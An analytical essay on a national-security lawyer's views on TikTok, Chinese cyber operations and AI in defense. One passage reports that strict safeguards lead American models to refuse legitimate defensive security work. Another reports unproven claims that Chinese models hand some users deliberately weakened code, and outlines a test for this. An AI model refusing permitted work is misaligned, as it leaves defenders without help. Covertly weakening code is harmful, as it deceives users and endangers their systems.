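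Christopher Newman, a law professor on the panel, asked for the "middle step" between China knowing he watched Taylor Swift videos and a threat to the country. Jaffer answered that AI could combine the records into profiles and pick out people with secrets and weaknesses. Location data might show that an official was seeing a psychiatrist, or was at someone else's house at three in the morning. Chinese intelligence could then pressure that person for classified information.

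This is a believable account of how a spy agency might choose its targets. It applies best to people who know secrets, and Newman pointed out that the government already kept TikTok off the phones of its employees and contractors. Those bans don't cover spouses, friends and people who will take government jobs later, but they address some of the danger with much less burden on everyone else.

Jaffer also accused the party of using TikTok's recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses what each user sees, to spread propaganda. He said TikTok had suppressed material on Tibet, Taiwan and the Uyghurs, and had for days amplified videos praising a letter by Osama bin Laden. The brief says only that lawmakers "questioned" whether TikTok had boosted the videos, and makes its argument "regardless" of the answer.

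### The First Amendment objections

Newman thought the propaganda argument was on "extremely shaky" ground. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans notify the post office before they could receive communist propaganda. Newman reasoned that even if TikTok were nothing but a Chinese newspaper, Americans would have a right to read it. He thought the data argument had a better chance, but the government would still have to show that it wasn't restricting far more speech than necessary.

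Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, agreed that Jaffer's security concerns were legitimate. But she objected that the law threatened an "ocean of speech" to stop a small amount of propaganda, and that it left every other social media company free to collect the same data. She preferred a privacy law that would cover them all. She added that people who had built an audience on TikTok could not simply take it to another platform.

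Jaffer replied that TikTok's American company had no free-speech rights of its own because ByteDance controlled it completely. He also compared the law to the long-standing limits on foreign ownership of radio stations. Ruane answered that courts allow stricter rules for radio because frequencies are limited, and that the Supreme Court had refused to extend that reasoning to the internet. Jaffer countered that the internet case she had in mind, *Reno v. ACLU*, involved neither foreign ownership nor national security.

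He also argued that nobody has a right to an account on a private platform, since TikTok can remove any user. This was his weakest reply, because the First Amendment restrains the government and the government was threatening to close the platform, as both Newman and Ruane pointed out.

His answer to *Lamont* was better. He argued that people who read *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, know whose views they are getting, while TikTok's users want to hear from their friends and can't tell when a government has changed which friends they hear from. That difference is real, but it supports a duty to disclose such interference at least as well as it supports a forced sale.

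### The ruling and the sale

Jaffer predicted that TikTok would lose "in a big way," and on January 17, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, rather than adopting Jaffer's view that it gave TikTok no protection, and found that the government's interest in protecting Americans' data was enough to justify the law. Justice Neil Gorsuch, for whom Jaffer once clerked, wrote separately that the Court was right not to endorse the argument about covert manipulation of content. The Court's reasoning was closer to Newman's view of which argument could survive.

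President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement of the 2024 law, and ByteDance completed a deal in January 2026. A new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, now runs the American business. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, and investors including Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment group MGX now have management control, according to PYMNTS's *TikTok US Security Chief to Testify Before House Panel on China Concerns* (2026). ByteDance's stake is just below the 20% at which the law treats a company as under foreign control.

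Whether the sale addresses Jaffer's concern depends mainly on the algorithm. The former officials argued in their brief that as long as TikTok used an algorithm developed and managed in China, the party could access the data wherever TikTok stored it. By that standard, new owners and American servers would not be enough. Those involved in the sale have not fully disclosed their arrangement, and in July 2026 the House Select Committee was planning to question the venture's security chief about ByteDance's remaining role.

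Newman had raised this problem at the symposium, asking whether an independent American TikTok could sign a contract to keep using ByteDance's algorithm and sending the company data. Jaffer replied, "I don't know what I think about that case," and said that the statute did not deal with it. The statute does deal with it, by requiring the president to find that a sale rules out any continuing operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm or an agreement to share data.

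He also insisted that day that ByteDance would never give up the algorithm, because TikTok was "a propaganda arm and a collection tool" and money was not the point. If the new owners really do control the algorithm under the deal, he was wrong about that, but otherwise the danger he described remains.

### Chinese companies in American courts

In his House testimony Jaffer also discussed another kind of access, the use of American courts by Chinese companies against their critics. One of his examples was the chipmaker YMTC, which in June 2024 sued Roslyn Layton, a fellow at his institute, NSI, over a report that called it a Chinese military chipmaker. The Defense Department had put YMTC on its list of Chinese military companies that January. He also described the carmaker BYD's defamation suit against an American manufacturing group. BYD lost, but the case took nearly two years.

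He suggested that Congress make foreign litigants disclose their government ties and meet a higher standard before a suit can go forward. Losing plaintiffs might have to pay the other side's legal fees or damages. These ideas would help researchers who can't afford to defend themselves even when they are right. Some would also burden a foreign company with a good claim, because he proposed the tougher standard for foreign litigants in general, not only those Beijing controls.

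### Restrictions on China and freedom at home

Jaffer opposes most new rules for American technology companies, but measures against China often regulate those same companies. Export controls restrict where Nvidia can sell, and limits on outbound investment restrict what venture capitalists can buy. He deals with this conflict partly by preferring incentives. His support for the TikTok law is consistent with that preference, since tax breaks can't free a company from its duties to the Chinese state.

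His standards of evidence are harder to reconcile. He wants "actual, demonstrable bad behavior" before the government restrains a successful company at home, but his case against TikTok relied heavily on what Chinese law would let Beijing do. He did have some evidence of misconduct, including ByteDance's use of data to track American journalists. Still, Newman and Ruane were asking for much the same proof of harm that he demands from domestic regulators. He could fairly say that a hostile intelligence service hides its work, so waiting for proof would mean acting too late. People who worry about rare AI disasters make a similar argument for acting early, but he gives their argument much less credit.

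Jaffer's view of Ruane's privacy law would have shown his priorities, because the law would reduce the data available to China by regulating American companies as well. He did not take up the idea, and said only that what Facebook or Google knows about people is "immaterial," since those companies do not answer to the Chinese Communist Party. Rick Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA who is just as suspicious of Beijing, told The Cipher Brief in 2025 that the United States needs such a law.

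Sujit Raman, who moderated the symposium, asked whether America was copying China by forcing foreign companies into joint ventures with domestic partners and making them store data locally. Jaffer thought the TikTok law was consistent with America's long-standing limits on foreign ownership of broadcasters. Fourteen months later, TikTok's American business became a joint venture.

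## How does he see AI in cyber conflict and defense?

Jaffer believes the United States is already fighting a low-level war in cyberspace, and doing badly because its adversaries face almost no consequences for attacking it. He wants Washington to say publicly which attacks it will punish and to work much more closely with the companies that own the country's networks. He thinks AI makes the problem worse because it helps attackers get more out of the data they steal.

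Jaffer set out his views most fully in written testimony to a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee on September 24, 2024. He raised three concerns: Chinese technology inside other countries' networks, China's use of AI and stolen intellectual property, and Chinese hackers' access to American critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

### Chinese equipment in foreign networks

In 2015 China announced a Digital Silk Road, which offers other countries help with telecom networks, AI, cloud computing and surveillance technology. Much of the equipment comes from Huawei. A company that supplies the core of a phone network may be able to copy the traffic, alter it or shut the network down. Jaffer bases this mainly on a 2012 House Intelligence Committee report by Dutch Ruppersberger and Jaffer's former boss, Mike Rogers. The passages he quotes describe what China could do with such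 access but don't give a case of China doing it.

His best-known figure is Huawei's share of Africa's 4G networks, which he described more strongly to senators than in writing. In writing, he cited a source for the claim that Huawei and its components make up almost 70% of those networks. He told the senators that Huawei "controlled" 70% of them, according to the record that Hendrix (2024) published in *Transcript*. A supplier has opportunities to spy or sabotage, but the local phone company still runs the network.

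Jaffer wants tax incentives for companies to replace Chinese equipment at home and in allied countries, and to build computing and communications infrastructure abroad. China has since adopted the same method. In December 2025 he told another Senate panel that Huawei, which supplies 70% of Indonesia's network equipment, had offered to replace the rest for free (Senate Commerce Committee, *Signal Under Siege*, 2026). The offer is a good argument for his incentives, since few governments will turn down a free network because Washington warns them to, unless someone offers them another.

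### What AI changes for attackers and defenders

In 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. American intelligence agencies reported in February 2024 that a Chinese state-owned company intended to put at least $13.7 billion into emerging industries, including AI and advanced chips. Jaffer cites both and argues that China is now innovating on top of the technology it stole.

In cyber conflict, the stolen data matters sooner than the stolen technology. Jaffer was mainly concerned with spying when he warned that AI could combine TikTok's data with stolen records, but at the 2024 hearing he said the resulting "targeting packages" would also serve covert messaging. His evidence on messaging is thin. The intelligence agencies said that China was experimenting with generative AI in its influence operations, and that TikTok accounts run by a Chinese propaganda arm had reportedly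 targeted candidates from both parties in 2022. Neither finding shows whether the messages changed anyone's mind.

By December 2025 he had a stronger example in Anthropic's recent report that Chinese state hackers had used its AI programming tool, Claude Code, for partly autonomous attacks on nearly three dozen governments and private organizations. He also quoted an intelligence assessment that China's military probably plans to use language models to create fake news, imitate people and support network attacks.

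The Claude Code case complicates his wider argument about the AI race, because the hackers used an American product. Staying ahead of China doesn't help much if Chinese hackers can use American models. But Anthropic runs Claude on its own systems, so it was able to notice the campaign and disrupt it. No company could have done that if the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

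Jaffer said much less about defenders in his 2024 testimony. He warned that American companies release products so quickly that they don't always build in security, and suggested that the government use its purchasing to reward those that do. He also wanted the Pentagon to spend more on cyber capabilities and to buy from startups as well as from the same few contractors. He said this "as an investor," and his venture firm backs such startups. He did not explain how defenders could use AI, for instance to find flaws in their software before attackers do.

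David Kaye, a law professor who testified beside him, proposed a national privacy law, as Kate Ruane later did in the TikTok debate. Jaffer replied that Europe's privacy law had not stopped mass surveillance, but such a law could help without stopping it altogether. Jaffer preferred to cut off funding to the makers of surveillance tools, and described a group of about 20 investors who had promised not to build or sell technology for America's adversaries. He conceded that other investors, including foreign governments' funds, would probably take their place, and said Washington could then act against those investors.

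### Hackers inside critical infrastructure

Jaffer quotes testimony by the FBI director that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon took over hundreds of routers and used them to hide their reconnaissance of communications, energy, transport and water systems. American agencies concluded "with high confidence" that the hackers were preparing to move from office networks into the systems that control physical equipment. Access to a water plant's controls is of little use for spying, so the likelier purpose is sabotage.

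The intelligence agencies say that if Beijing thought a major war with the United States was close, it might attack infrastructure to slow American decisions, spread panic and interfere with troop movements. This is the best supported of Jaffer's three concerns, because several agencies published the findings and the hackers' choice of targets is hard to explain in any other way.

Senator Pete Ricketts asked Jaffer why Russia had failed to cripple Ukraine with cyberattacks. Jaffer credited American technology and years of joint preparation, and said Russia had probably not got deep enough into Ukrainian networks before it invaded. He thinks China has learned from this and is waiting until it is deep inside both Taiwan's networks and America's, and that fear of the United States is not the reason for the delay.

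Jaffer offered no evidence about Beijing's reasoning. In December 2025 he cited Xi Jinping's instruction to the Chinese military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, but that instruction doesn't show that China has decided to invade. If Jaffer is right that China is waiting for better access, finding and removing the hackers would delay an attack more reliably than a threat would. He also asked for their removal, but focused mostly on retaliation.

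### Red lines and retaliation

The last of his ten recommendations in 2024 was a public policy of cyber deterrence. (Most of the others were economic measures he had already proposed, such as research funding and light regulation.) The United States would announce which attacks it won't tolerate, talk about some of its offensive capabilities, and punish violators openly enough for other countries to notice. The punishment could be a cyberattack, sanctions or something else. He argues that an adversary who doesn't know where the limits are will keep testing them.

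Ricketts pointed out that a country that reveals a cyber weapon helps its enemy prepare for it. Jaffer answered that the military keeps some conventional weapons secret and talks about others. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a missile still works after the enemy has read about it, while a cyberattack often depends on a software flaw that the enemy can fix quickly once they know where it is. Washington could still say what it can do without saying how, though a vague threat is less convincing.

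Others object that open threats could start a larger conflict. Jaffer replies that the conflict has already started and is getting worse.

Jaffer overstated Washington's inaction when he told Ricketts, "We don't do anything." He gave North Korea's attack on Sony as an example, but the United States sanctioned North Korea over that attack in January 2015. His own written testimony also describes how the FBI had just taken down a Chinese network of more than 250,000 infected devices, though he could fairly say that losing a tool does Beijing very little harm. By December 2025 he was more careful, and said that when the government does enforce its limits, it does so where other adversaries can't see.

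The hardest part is deciding what counts as an attack. In 2024 Americans learned that another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, had broken into the country's phone companies. The hackers took call records and some private communications of people in government and politics. Jaffer wants Washington to treat an attack on communications infrastructure as an attack on the nation. But Salt Typhoon's hacking was mainly espionage, which the United States also conducts against its rivals, and a red line against spying would be hard to enforce and awkward to defend. One against planting the means of sabotage in a water system would be much clearer.

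*The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, agrees that the United States lacks a credible deterrent and should impose costs on Chinese operations. It also recommends strengthening networks and rebuilding the federal government's capacity. Deterrence and defense depend on each other, since a threat to retaliate is more believable from a country that can withstand the response.

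### What government and companies should share

Jaffer thinks no company, or even a whole industry, can defend itself alone against several foreign militaries and intelligence services. He told Ricketts that American companies hesitate to work with the government because they fear regulation and lawsuits, while officials are afraid to give them classified information, especially in large amounts. He wants both sides to share what they know about attackers. His 2024 written testimony makes no recommendation on this, but in December 2025 he called it the most effective thing Congress could do. He asked Congress to renew the 2015 information-sharing law, which it had just extended for a short period, and to widen the law's scope, add more protection from lawsuits and regulators, and create new incentives.

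His main example was Salt Typhoon. He said the government had spotted the hackers in other networks before they targeted the phone companies, but had not realized what they were doing. He compared this to the failure to connect the clues before the September 11 attacks. If he has the facts right, sharing information faster might have helped.

In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, moved to require them to secure their networks. That November, under a new chairman, it reversed course and relied on voluntary cooperation. Jaffer called the January effort "rushed." Senator Ben Ray Luján compared the reversal to leaving the front door unlocked after a burglary, with the FCC taking the companies' word that they had installed deadbolts.

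Another witness, Daniel Gizinski, an executive at the satellite company Comtech, gave evidence that supports Luján's argument. He said some operators still don't encrypt their satellite links, even though doing so is cheap and simple and many voluntary standards call for it. Like Jaffer, he preferred incentives to rigid rules. But if companies skip a cheap precaution that their own industry recommends, they may need something other than more information about Chinese hackers.

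Jaffer's own account of the past decade also weakens his case for more legal protection. The 2015 law already protected companies that share information, and he admitted in 2024 that the country had tried partnership for ten years and was "just not very good at it." More legal protection might fix that, but he hasn't pointed to companies that held back useful information because the existing protection was too weak.

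The administration now takes a similar position. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross warned against overregulating AI and called for deeper collaboration with industry against China, as Starks (2026) reported in *National cyber director*.

### Chinese models in American defenses

In July 2026 Jaffer discussed AI and cyber defense with Paul Saunders on the podcast episode "The Cost of Second Place in the AI Race." The Center for the National Interest's written introduction presents the host's case but doesn't include Jaffer's answers. According to the introduction, whoever leads in AI decides what the world's systems run on, who gets access and what goes into the models, including political censorship in the Chinese case. It adds that American companies are using Chinese open-weight models anyway, even to defend their own infrastructure, sometimes because they are cheaper or because American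 models are "constrained from doing the work."

The second reason is that an American model with strict safeguards may refuse to help defenders test a system. To find out whether a flaw is dangerous, a security team may need to write code that exploits it, and its request for help looks the same as a criminal's. A team that downloads an open-weight model can alter it to refuse less, and can run it without sending details of its system's weaknesses to another company. American developers could win back some of these users by checking who they are and giving verified defenders fewer restrictions.

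Defenders who use open-weight models give up some capability. The introduction says Chinese models have by some measures pulled ahead, but the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026).

The introduction also mentions "reported evidence" that Chinese models may give certain users deliberately weakened code. It cites no study and gives no numbers, so the claim should be treated with caution. A fair test would give a model the same programming task many times, change only the description of the user, and count the security flaws in each set of answers. A consistent difference would be a good reason to keep the model away from sensitive systems. It wouldn't prove that the weakening was deliberate, because training a model to avoid certain political subjects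 could also make it worse at tasks that mention them. Companies that use such a model can at least check its code before running it, as they should with code from any model.

According to an editor's note, OpenAI later attributed a security incident discussed in the episode to its own models. Jaffer spoke before OpenAI gave that explanation, and the incident can't support any point he drew from it about a hostile attacker. It is better evidence that an American developer's mistakes can cause harm outside the company.

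### Who decides how the military uses AI?

In 2026 Jaffer moderated *AI on the Battlefield*, a National Security Institute (NSI) panel about the limits that AI developers place on military use of their models. The panelists were Charles Cleveland, a retired general who advises the defense software company Palantir; Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national-security partnerships; Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank; and Nathan Leamer, who runs a technology policy consultancy. NSI's notice lists questions about how much authority the government should have over an AI system once it is in use and what lasting arrangements the government and developers need, but it doesn't include Jaffer's own answers.

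The notice refers only to "recent developments" in classified settings, but the best-known case is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

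On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A month earlier, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

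The government's argument has some merit. A commander can't rely on a tool that its supplier might change or withhold in the middle of an operation, and voters can remove the officials who decide how to fight but not a company's executives. But the developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and companies are normally free to decline a sale. Under Jaffer's 2023 and 2024 proposals, the people closest to the technology would write the first rules for its safe use, but the proposals don't cover what should happen when the customer who objects to those rules is the Pentagon.
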